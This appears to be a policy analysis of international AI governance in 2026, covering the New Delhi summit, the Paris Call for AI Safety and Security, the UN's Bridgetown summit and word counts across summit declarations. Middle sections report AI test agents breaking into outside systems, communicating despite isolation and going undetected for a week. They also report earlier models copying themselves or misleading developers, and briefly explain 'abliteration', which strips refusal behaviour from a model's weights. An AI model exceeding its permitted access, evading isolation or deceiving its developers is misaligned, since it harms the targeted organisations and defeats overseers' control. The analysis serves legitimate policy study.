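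Computing power is less certain to improve safety. A government that can run an open model on its own machines can test it without relying on a foreign company's claims, and it is less exposed if a supplier withdraws. But it needs trained testers as well as chips, and most buyers of computing power will use it to build products. Wider access can also enable more people to misuse a dangerous open model. These problems don't justify denying poor countries access to computing power, but access alone won't make them safer.

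The argument from access therefore covers a large group of harms that the British organisers had left aside, such as bad medical advice in a language the developers do not speak. Governments still need someone to check whether frontier models could help create an engineered virus, because it could spread to countries with excellent local-language models as easily as to any others. Vaishnaw treated access as part of safety. Kratsios used part of the same argument to present safety as an obstacle to access, saying that a focus on safety excludes developing countries.

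The declaration also left out several present harms that have little to do with frontier AI. It did not mention human rights, privacy or bias, which governments had listed at Bletchley Park. Amnesty International, which said AI in India contributes to "systems of mass surveillance", called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The unions that had criticised the first summit for neglecting workers got principles on retraining, but nothing on the use of algorithms to dismiss workers.

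Some participants in New Delhi tried to connect access with safety. Brookings reported that Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of his report and that civil-society groups discussed how to test models that already score near the top of existing benchmarks. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans safety research and training suited to developing countries. The network could design the local tests that Bhatia and colleagues want, but the governments that endorsed the declaration have not promised to fund them.

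## After New Delhi: safety returns at other meetings while Geneva plans the next summit

In February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". By the end of November, outside the summit series, heads of government and AI companies had signed a text in Paris about cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, and the United Nations had asked its member states to work out a common framework for managing AI's dangers. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, had outlined its plans in August.

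### The G7 at Évian and the first UN dialogue

France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted its summit at Évian in June. Political leaders met the heads of AI companies there on 17 June, and ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, described the Paris meeting in November as a continuation of those contacts. The signatories in Paris also listed "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts they were building on. The United States, Britain and Japan are G7 members, so President Emmanuel Macron did not have to persuade them to come to Évian. But the G7 does not include China or any developing country.

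The United Nations, by contrast, opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, to all its members. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He can't have meant this literally. The UN has 193 members, and about 118 countries had attended the New Delhi summit five months earlier, so no more than about 75 members can have missed it. He was probably counting only some kinds of meeting. Still, his point that most countries have had little say in the rules for AI is hard to dispute.

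The UN also has a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had backed plans for both the panel and the dialogue in the Paris statement of February 2025. The panel does for the UN roughly what Yoshua Bengio's group does for the summits, but it covers more subjects. On 22 November it released a short paper on helping countries build their own AI capacity, which stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. Researchers had made the same argument around the New Delhi summit, where it was part of the case for wider access to AI.

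The American government has shown little sympathy for such projects. It reportedly asked France to keep the UN out of the Paris statement, and in New Delhi the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected all global governance of AI. The dialogue and the panel can't impose rules on anyone, so the US probably objects to what they might lead to. Kratsios had also warned against symbolic efforts, so a UN body is open to criticism whether or not it has powers.

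### The break-ins of summer 2026

During the same summer, AI agents broke into computer systems without permission. The best-documented case began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

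At Bletchley Park, the group on loss of control had judged AI systems fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting and planned poorly. Neither reason was very reassuring after July. OpenAI eventually contained its agents, so this was far from the permanent escape that some researchers fear. But for a week after the attack, the company did not know its agents needed containing, so it could not correct them.

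Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited these incidents as the reason for the special summit that the UN and Barbados held in November. In an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, he spoke of models that had hacked into websites and taken actions that conflicted with the goals people had given them. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI, including its risks, in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

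The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would presumably include a president who praised AI for helping farmers, and because AI had become more important in business and politics since the previous September for many reasons besides the break-ins. Gill's account of why the UN called its summit is stronger evidence, because he helped to organise it. The developers had also changed their tone. At a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke about the dangers, the Associated Press reported. In November Guterres cited such warnings from the industry as a reason for governments to act.

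The wording of November's Paris text is perhaps the best evidence that the incidents mattered. Signatories wanted to share information about "AI control incidents", and developers promised ways to shut down a model during training and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a company's internal test, so testing the model before public release would have come too late to prevent the damage.

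### The Norwegian and Finnish call for control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued the first of the autumn's three appeals, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in September, during the week when heads of government address the General Assembly. Neither country has a leading AI company.

"Control" is narrower than "safety". It is hard to discuss controlling frontier models without raising the possibility of losing control of them, which the last two summit declarations had left out.

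Neither Finland nor Norway had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement in its own name, although the European Union, to which Finland belongs, had endorsed both. So the two countries were not simply asking others to keep a promise they had all made earlier.

Their call influenced both texts that followed. The signatories in Paris said their own commitments built partly on it, and Finland and Norway were among the first to sign. Crediting the call is less than endorsing it, so the Paris signatures do not show that those governments accepted everything in it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) paraphrased the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, as saying that participants at the UN's summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's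 *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call.

### What governments and companies promised in Paris

Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, some at the Élysée Palace and many by video. They included heads of government, researchers such as Bengio, and executives from seven companies. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

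The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the earlier work that the signatories were building on, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The list omits France's own AI Action Summit, the New Delhi summit and Bengio's report. France had given the report and the companies' commitments very little attention in February 2025, but 21 months later it was asking companies for new promises on the same risks.

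The signatories used firmer verbs for some subjects than for others. The table separates what they "commit" or "agree" to do from what they only "recognise" or "acknowledge". It uses the Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

| Subject | Promises | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publication of findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format and a public repository | The international network of testing institutes can help make results comparable |
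| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | – |
| Disclosure | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | – |
| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | – |
| Open models | – | Removing a model's safeguards is a risk, but open models also bring benefits |
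| Incidents | Information sharing, reporting and early warning in general | Common categories and prompt sharing would be valuable; a new cooperation mechanism is worth exploring |
| Liability | – | Laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | Companies need reporting lines that protect their own researchers |

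The evaluation framework covers misuse, particularly in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers risks from models that act more independently or pursue goals their developers did not intend. These are close to the two categories of risk that the British chose for the Bletchley Park summit.

A standard format would make results from different institutes comparable. If a British institute reports that a model completed 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and a Canadian one uses other tasks and rates the same model a "moderate" danger, nobody can tell whether the two agree. If both used the same tasks and scale, a government without its own institute could also use the results. The idea resembles the public comparison of companies that the French organiser Anne Bouverot proposed in July 2024.

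As written, the promise about safety standards is the most demanding one in the text. It covers a model from design to use and puts developers under the oversight of national authorities. But what it requires depends on the standards those authorities have set, so a company in a country with no standards could keep the promise by doing nothing. The EU has legal requirements for general-purpose models, which developers that sell there must already meet. The American government's testing centre works with companies on voluntary standards.

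Reporting incidents matters most when several companies share a weakness. If an agent at one laboratory escapes its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, a prompt warning lets the others fix the flaw before their own agents find it. *Regulación de la IA*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Diario Huarpe, compared the plan to an aircraft's "black box", which preserves a record of what went wrong. The comparison explains the purpose well, but the signatories did not promise to keep such records and agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating would help and what it might cover.

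The developers' promise to build shutdown mechanisms is also limited to operations "within their control". A developer can't switch off an open model that people have downloaded and are running on their own computers. The signatories acknowledged a related risk in the text, which they called "abliteration", a technique for finding the internal pattern that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and removing it from the weights. Companies that publish open models, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, signed the text, but it did not oblige them to do anything about this risk.

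According to ABC Color, the French presidency said that AI companies had committed for the first time to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. This somewhat undervalues the Seoul summit, where 16 companies had promised to manage severe risks in a text that the Paris signatories cited. It would be fairer to say that several major developers and a group of governments had now signed the same detailed text about those risks.

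### Six states at first, then more

The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups signed too, including AI Safety Connect, which organised the discussion of "red lines" at the UN in 2025, and Bengio's organisation LawZero.

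Five of the ten companies that signed in Paris had been among the original 16 in Seoul. Google and Meta had also signed in Seoul but did not sign in Paris, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, published in The Next Web. Amazon and xAI did not sign either, nor did any Chinese company. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, four months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

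It is less certain whether Britain and Japan signed, and if so, when. Both prime ministers took part in the meeting, as did the president or prime minister of Sierra Leone, but none of the three countries is on the Canadian list. The Dutch government's copy, dated 10 November, lists nine states, including these three, and gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine. These nine are France and the eight countries whose leaders the Élysée named as participants. Either the three governments joined within a day, or someone in The Hague mistook a list of participants for a list of signatories. That evening Stanciuc still reported six countries.

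The British Prime Minister's Office described Andy Burnham's part in the meeting in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), but did not mention a signature. He spoke about cancer and dementia treatment, said it was important to be clear about AI's risks, and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. His office published this about two hours before the Élysée posted the declaration, so the omission is only weak evidence that Britain had refused to sign. If Britain did refuse, its reason is harder to guess than in February 2025, when it complained about a lack of clarity on governance and too little attention to national security, but the new text dealt with weapons, cyber-attacks and companies' duties.

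After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges between countries on assessing risk and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The second point would be a reason for caution about a common framework, but not for refusing the text outright, since the signatories left standards to national authorities.

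The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc's report gives no reason. The commitment to outside evaluation under government oversight is hard to reconcile with Washington's warnings against excessive regulation, though it does not create the global governance that Kratsios had rejected. Three of the best-known American AI companies signed even though their government did not. In Seoul, by contrast, the United States had endorsed the government texts, while its companies made their promises in a separate one.

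China did not sign either, but the Élysée did not name it among the participants, so this tells us less than its missing endorsement in Seoul, where a Chinese delegation was present. The European Union also had no official representative, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although the EU makes the common rules on AI for its members.

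By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to Macron. The number of states had tripled in two weeks if the Canadian list was right, or doubled if the Dutch one was. That is still far fewer than the 91 endorsers the New Delhi Declaration gained within days, but those governments had accepted a text that committed them to almost nothing.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

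CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. She also noted that the companies had promised shutdown switches and outside testing without any shared limits on risk.

The absence of limits is a serious gap. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set its own threshold. In the Paris Call, developers promise to have the means of stopping a model, but they don't commit to when they will use them. If an agent started to probe an outside company's network during a test, one developer might shut it down at once while another let it run to see how far it would get. Both would have kept the promise as long as the switch worked. With shared limits, developers would know when to act. The new text does not revive the plan for such limits that ministers made in Seoul.

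Enforcement is the other weakness. The Élysée's statement about the meeting included neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews, and Diario Huarpe pointed out that no international authority can order a company to suspend a model. The newspaper also described a dispute between researchers, who want deep access to models to test them properly, and companies, which say too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. The text favours the companies, since developers support outside evaluation only "as appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that the text lets it continue.

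The Call is still more specific than anything governments had agreed since Seoul, and a promise to disclose known risks gives journalists and rival companies something to check. The French and Dutch copies also include the word "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy, which came out about an hour before the French one, does not. Somebody seems to have asked for the addition late, and it does not provide a way to carry out verification.

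Macron is not known to have answered CeSIA directly, but he later suggested a measure that would partly meet its objection. In his video message to the summit in Barbados, he argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles to get access to markets. A developer that refused would lose customers, which is a stronger incentive than bad publicity. Google and Meta, both outside the Call, earn a lot of money in Europe. But France could not easily impose such a condition alone, because the EU sets the main rules for selling AI models across its single market, and no EU official had been at the meeting. The American government would also very likely treat the condition as an attack on its companies, to judge by JD Vance's speech in Paris.

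### The Bridgetown request for a framework within a year

The UN and Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with more than 250 participants. The name recalled the first summit, at Bletchley Park, but the hosts understood safety more broadly. Gill told Goldberg that risks can arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from frontier models built in a few laboratories in the United States or China. One of the two roundtables covered managing risk, including how to evaluate models and learn from incidents. The other covered access, inclusion and the representation of languages and cultures.

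The choice of Barbados reflected the same idea. Gill said the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape the response, an argument Barbados had also made about climate change. When an interviewer raised the case of an AI agent breaking into a Barbadian bank, Mottley agreed that the laboratory behind it should have to pay. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch", the power to block a laboratory's models in an emergency, as a condition of sale.

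The Paris Call gives the switch to the developer. Mottley wanted the buyer to have one too, which would protect a country whose supplier was slow or unwilling to act. But it would not protect the bank in the interviewer's question, because an agent running on a computer abroad could attack a Barbadian bank whether or not anyone in Barbados had access to the model. Her government would have to rely on the developer to stop the agent, or on a court to make the developer pay. The Paris signatories had recognised the need for clear responsibility across borders but had not settled who should pay.

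Guterres and Mottley closed the meeting with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request is that UN member states begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which Guterres urged them to develop within a year. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise implement them.

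The plan is less ambitious than a treaty. Gill had said before the meeting that countries would make different choices about regulation but might share a vocabulary, tests with comparable results, and reports of serious incidents and near misses. An aviation accident in one country can lead to safer aircraft everywhere because investigators share what they find, but AI companies have no comparable practice. Gill also thought governments should consider insurance and prepare for some risks to come about despite their precautions.

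The call is weakest on funding. It urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of advanced chips, which neighbouring countries would share so that each had a basic level of computing power. Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, for which he hopes to raise about $3 billion at first, the same size as the fund he had proposed in New Delhi nine months earlier. But the call names no donors and contains no firm financial promises, as Berliner Zeitung reported.

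The hosts issued the call themselves, so it resembles the chair's summaries of earlier summits more than a declaration with signatories. Berliner Zeitung wrote that it was unclear who would formally join and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan wrote that neither country had supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. That fits China's absence from the Seoul texts and the American refusal to back the latest edition of Bengio's report, but both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Park declaration. The British and Japanese positions on the new framework are also unclear.

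Even friendly participants stressed different things. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, admitted by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", then said that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. The Finnish ministry of transport and communications concluded that people should develop AI in a human-centred and well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly, a message much like New Delhi's. Military AI was not on the agenda, but Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons at the meeting.

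The request will also soon lose its main sponsor, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will decide how hard to press governments for a framework by November 2027.

### What the United States signed instead

The American government still took part in some international talks on AI that autumn. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

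A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might reasonably take it for an attack by the American state. With a quick call, the American government could explain what had happened, and both sides would be better able to stop the agent. The two countries would not have to agree on how to regulate AI or include anyone else. Other governments would benefit from the lower risk of conflict, but they would have no say in what the two discuss and might not be told about it.

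The United States was also willing to sign a text with a larger group when the subject was supply chains. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the declaration came out of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance that India had joined during the New Delhi summit. The ten countries agreed to protect the technology, energy and transport that advanced AI depends on, reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and set up working groups on subjects such as innovation policy and security.

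"Security" here means that a hostile country can't cut off the supply of chips or steal a design. A model that helps someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous even if every part of its data centre came from a trusted ally. The declaration fits Vance's view in Paris that the main danger comes from foreign adversaries, though Trump still planned to meet Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen four days later. The declaration also makes it hard to attribute the missing American signature in Paris to a general dislike of joint texts. "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone," the State Department said, using Trump's preferred abbreviation for AI.

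Britain and Japan signed in San Francisco, and the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow. The Netherlands was one of the first six to sign the Paris Call, so at least one government saw no conflict between the two documents.

### Three meetings in 2027

Gill named three meetings in 2027 where governments could turn the autumn's proposals into something practical. The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due at UN headquarters in New York in May, the Swiss summit follows in June, and G20 leaders meet in Manchester in December.

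Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the top of the G20's agenda and that Britain would try to advance work on international standards. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States, China, India and Japan are all members. But its leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so any of them could block a line about loss of control. Burnham also wants to use the presidency to apply AI to major global problems, which will compete with safety for space on the agenda. The Manchester meeting comes just after Bridgetown's deadline, so leaders could take up the framework there if it is finished.

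On 12 August 2026, Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported the broad outline of the Geneva meeting. The attack on Hugging Face was public by then, but Stubb and Støre had not yet issued their call, and the Paris and Bridgetown meetings were still three months away. The final declaration can go beyond this outline, because a host can add to an agenda long after announcing it. France and India were still circulating drafts within about two weeks of their summits.

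Switzerland is not on either of the first two lists of signatories to the Paris Call. But it endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments planned to define when a model's risks become severe. As host of the next summit in the series, it will be in charge of the draft.

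## How far the agendas moved, and why

Counting words in the texts that governments endorsed gives a rough measure of how far the summits moved away from safety. The table shows how often words beginning with "safe", "risk", "innovat", "inclusi" and "sustainab" appear per 1,000 words, with the raw count in brackets. The counts were made by hand and exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories. A hyphenated word counts if either half begins with one of these stems, so "pro-innovation" and "fail-safe" are included.

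| Text | Length in words | safe- | risk- | innovat- | inclusi- | sustainab- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 13.2 (15) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) | 5.3 (6) | 2.6 (3) |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 682 | 19.1 (13) | 5.9 (4) | 7.3 (5) | 7.3 (5) | 4.4 (3) |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 796 | 7.5 (6) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) | 5.0 (4) | 7.5 (6) |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 (4) | 0 | 0 |
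| Paris Call, November 2026 | 877 | 9.1 (8) | 14.8 (13) | 3.4 (3) | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows use *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* and the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The others use the copies published by the Prime Minister of Canada, India's Ministry of External Affairs and Government.nl. The Paris Call is from outside the summit series and is included for comparison. The table omits the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control and the Bridgetown Call to Action, which were appeals from their sponsors rather than texts that a group of governments had agreed on.

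In texts this short, one extra word changes a rate by about one point, so only large differences mean much. The clearest pattern is in the word "risk". It became rarer at every summit until it disappeared in New Delhi, then returned in the Paris Call at nearly its Bletchley rate.

"Safe" is a worse guide to how far the agenda moved. Its rate rose in Seoul, even as leaders were adding other subjects, because they kept repeating the summit's three aims of safety, innovation and inclusivity. In the Seoul Declaration, "innovation", "inclusivity" and related words appear only in phrases that also contain "safe" or "safety", so the high rates for all three partly reflect a repeated slogan. The fall in "risk" at Seoul also exaggerates the change, because leaders left the details to their ministers. The Ministerial Statement, in the copy published by the Australian Government, has 22 words beginning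 with "risk", nearly the same rate as in the Bletchley Declaration.

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online reference page, reports a much steeper decline, from 82 uses of "safety" or "safe" at Bletchley Park to 38 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The last two figures match the table. But 82 is more than five times the number in the Bletchley Declaration, so Abraham must have included other documents from that summit. He also gives totals instead of rates, so part of the decline is due to his having fewer pages to count from later summits.

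The counts also do not suggest that inclusion or innovation replaced safety. Words about inclusion were about as common at Bletchley Park as in Paris, and New Delhi had none. The words that stand out in New Delhi are those beginning with "access" and "adopt", which appear seven times each. The Bletchley Declaration has "accessibility" once and no form of "adopt". Talk of adoption continued after safety language returned. "Adoption" appears four times in the Paris Call, where the signatories described their aim as laying the foundations for "safe adoption".

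### What governments promised, and by when

The second comparison covers what the endorsers of each text committed to do, because a government can mention risk often without promising anything about it.

| Text | Main undertakings | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks; develop national policies; support a research network | Governments | Meet again in 2024 |
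| Seoul texts | Connect safety institutes; propose thresholds for severe risk; complete the scientific report | Governments, with companies and researchers | Proposals and report before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement | Support public-interest AI; study effects on energy and jobs; start two UN projects | Governments and the founders of the new platform | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | Cooperate further; "take note of" voluntary projects | Whoever chooses to join a project | None |
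| Paris Call | Build a common framework for evaluation; disclose risks; be able to shut models down; protect whistleblowers | Governments, researchers and developers, with some separate duties | None |

By this measure, the safety work peaked at the Seoul summit, even though leaders talked about risk much less there than before. Seoul was the only summit where governments set a date for anything except their next meeting. Broadening the agenda therefore did not weaken the safety work at first.

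Follow-up on the deadlines set in Seoul depended on the next host. According to the official programme, *AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers asked some participants in the leaders' session to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments. France gave the Seoul promises no similar place in its main programme, and no threshold proposals were made by the deadline.

The Paris Call has the opposite weakness to the New Delhi Declaration. Its signatories divided the work between governments and developers in some detail and stressed the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". But they set no deadline and named no meeting at which anyone has to report progress.

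### Governance, access or investment?

The common description of the change as a move from safety to broader AI governance fits Seoul and, to a large extent, Paris. The word "governance" appears once in the Bletchley Declaration, six times in the Seoul Declaration and five times in the Paris statement. Some of what governments supported in Paris also fits the term. An observatory that measures data centres' electricity use can give governments a basis for rules, and a UN panel can tell countries without their own experts what scientists know.

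The investment pledges in Paris and New Delhi were separate from the shift toward broader governance. A company that builds a data centre in France has to follow French law, but its decision to build there does not add to the rules or institutions that govern AI. Because the pledges were the largest figures at either summit, reporters and visitors could easily conclude that investment was the main business.

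"Access and adoption" describes the New Delhi summit better than "governance". The word "governance" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Most of the declaration's projects are meant to spread AI, though some, such as the principles on retraining workers, could help governments steer it. When a ministry copies a successful crop-advice service from another country, more farmers get advice, but nobody has decided who is responsible if the advice ruins a harvest. Access can also raise governance questions, such as who may switch a system off or whether a supplier can refuse to sell computing power, but governments did not answer these in New Delhi.

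Anda Bologa of CEPA concluded after New Delhi that the summits now centred on growth and competition. She expected the countries that could offer computing power, training and finance to shape the agenda. Her prediction may still prove right for Geneva, but it did not hold for the other meetings of 2026, where the leaders of Finland and Norway, neither of which has a leading AI company, helped put control of frontier models back on the agenda.

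### What the host's freedom explains

The most obvious explanation is that each host could choose its own agenda. Before the first summit met, Yoon Suk Yeol had announced a five-part digital programme in which safety was one part. The French had doubts about frontier risk and wanted to promote their AI industry, and India wanted to show developing countries an affordable way to use AI. Velasco and colleagues observed in early 2025 that each summit's focus had "largely followed the host country's national priorities".

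The hosts' freedom to set the agenda explains how it could change, but not why all three hosts after Britain moved away from severe risk. One of them could have used the same freedom to choose an even narrower safety agenda. By co-chairing the leaders' session in Seoul, Sunak accepted the wider agenda within seven months of Britain's own summit, so Britain was not simply overruled.

France is the most useful case because Emmanuel Macron hosted both times. The word "risk" appears once in the statement from his February 2025 summit and 13 times in the Paris Call 21 months later. The host's identity cannot explain that difference. Macron was free to leave severe risk out and later to bring it back, and something else led him to change his mind, or at least his priorities.

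### What the American change of government explains

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit and long after France had chosen its themes. Joe Biden's government had already endorsed the new title in Seoul, where leaders declared that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit". The Trump administration could at most have affected the wording of the Paris statement.

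The case for American influence is stronger in New Delhi. Abraham lists the working groups that prepared the summit, including "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the declaration, these themes became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The safety group met in Chennai in December 2025 and the inclusion group in Hyderabad on 16 January 2026. By 10 February, India had a draft almost identical to the final declaration. Somebody therefore changed the wording, probably in the last weeks before the summit.

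The most likely reason for the changes in wording is that India wanted the United States to sign. American officials had reportedly disliked the language of inclusivity in Paris, and had removed "safety" from the name of their own testing institute. But there is no public record of who asked for the changes, and Indian officials could have predicted the American objections without hearing them. The words "secure" and "access" also suited India's emphasis.

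The three texts since January 2025 fit this explanation. The United States endorsed the least demanding of them, the New Delhi Declaration, and declined to endorse the other two. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that the new administration affected what governments could say in texts the United States joined, and had less influence on texts that other governments were willing to adopt without US support.

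### Money, membership and technical bodies

Economic competition is harder to test as an explanation because it was a motive from the start. Sunak expected the first summit to attract jobs and investment, and governments at Bletchley Park endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Its presence alone cannot explain why the agendas changed, though it may have grown stronger.

Bologa argued that it did, writing that the Paris summit "became a contest" over who could pay for computing power and bring AI into industry, and that Europe had reason to worry because it had less than 5% of the world's computing power for AI. She places the American Stargate project after the summit, but Macron was already comparing the French pledges with it on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened. The earlier date helps her argument because it means the French were responding to an American figure.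 Still, Stargate came much too late to explain themes that France had chosen in 2024. The competition had not eased by November 2026, when safety returned to the agenda. Six days after the Paris Call, ten governments signed a declaration on securing their supply chains for AI.

The number and variety of participants grew too, from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park to more than 100 countries in Paris. Many governments of poorer countries cared more about affordable computing power than about a model escaping from an American laboratory. But the agenda first widened at Seoul, when membership had hardly changed. Velasco and colleagues describe the Seoul summit as having the same participants and format as Bletchley Park. Leaders from ten mostly rich countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which has the table's highest rate of words about inclusion.

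After Seoul, it is difficult to tell whether wider participation broadened the agenda or the broader agenda widened participation. France set up working groups on five themes in the summer of 2024, before holding a much larger meeting, so it may have invited more countries because of the agenda it had already chosen. India had an interest in access both as a host and as a developing country. The list of endorsers is also a poor guide to what countries wanted. Nigeria co-chaired the Indian working group on inclusion with Switzerland but did not endorse the resulting declaration.

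A more favourable explanation is that leaders stopped discussing safety because they had handed it to specialists. There is good evidence that they meant to do this at the Seoul summit, where, according to the UK government, they agreed to connect their safety institutes. This division of work was sensible because a meeting of leaders is a bad place to compare test results.

Delegation is not the whole explanation, however, because governments at later summits would then have given the institutes instructions or asked for their findings. Instead, they mentioned neither the institutes nor their network in the Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration, and they gave nobody the political task of setting thresholds for severe risk. The transfer probably made it easier for hosts to leave safety out, since they could say the work was going on elsewhere, but it does not explain why they lost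 interest in the results.

### Autumn 2026 as a test of belief

The remaining explanation is that governments became less convinced of severe risk after 2023 and more convinced in 2026. Anne Bouverot said the French organisers saw no evidence that AI might escape human control. If such beliefs drive the agenda, an event that makes severe risk more credible should return safety to the agenda, even if the host, the American government and the economic pressures stay the same.

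The autumn of 2026 came close to this experiment. Macron was again the host, Trump was still president, and countries were still competing for investment, but AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer. In his message announcing the Paris Call, which Stanciuc reproduced in French, Macron wrote that AI was advancing very fast, added "On l'a déjà vu" ("We have already seen it"), and then referred to real risks to collective security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also linked the declaration to growing concern among political and business leaders about rogue agents that had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

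Scientific evidence alone had done much less. The experiments of December 2024, in which models tried to copy themselves or misled their developers, did not change the programme of the French summit two months later. The second edition of Yoshua Bengio's report was published less than three weeks before the New Delhi Declaration, but the declaration still did not address risk. Governments seem to have needed an incident with a victim before they responded. This is understandable, because artificial tests are easy to dismiss, but waiting for an incident is a worrying way to set priorities if the first serious one might be an engineered virus.

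The test is imperfect for three reasons. The French process may have begun before the incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) traces it to a meeting at the G7 summit on 17 June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Developers had also begun to warn governments more loudly, partly because of the incidents and perhaps partly because their models had improved. Finally, the group in Paris was small, so its members could agree on safety without satisfying 90 other governments.

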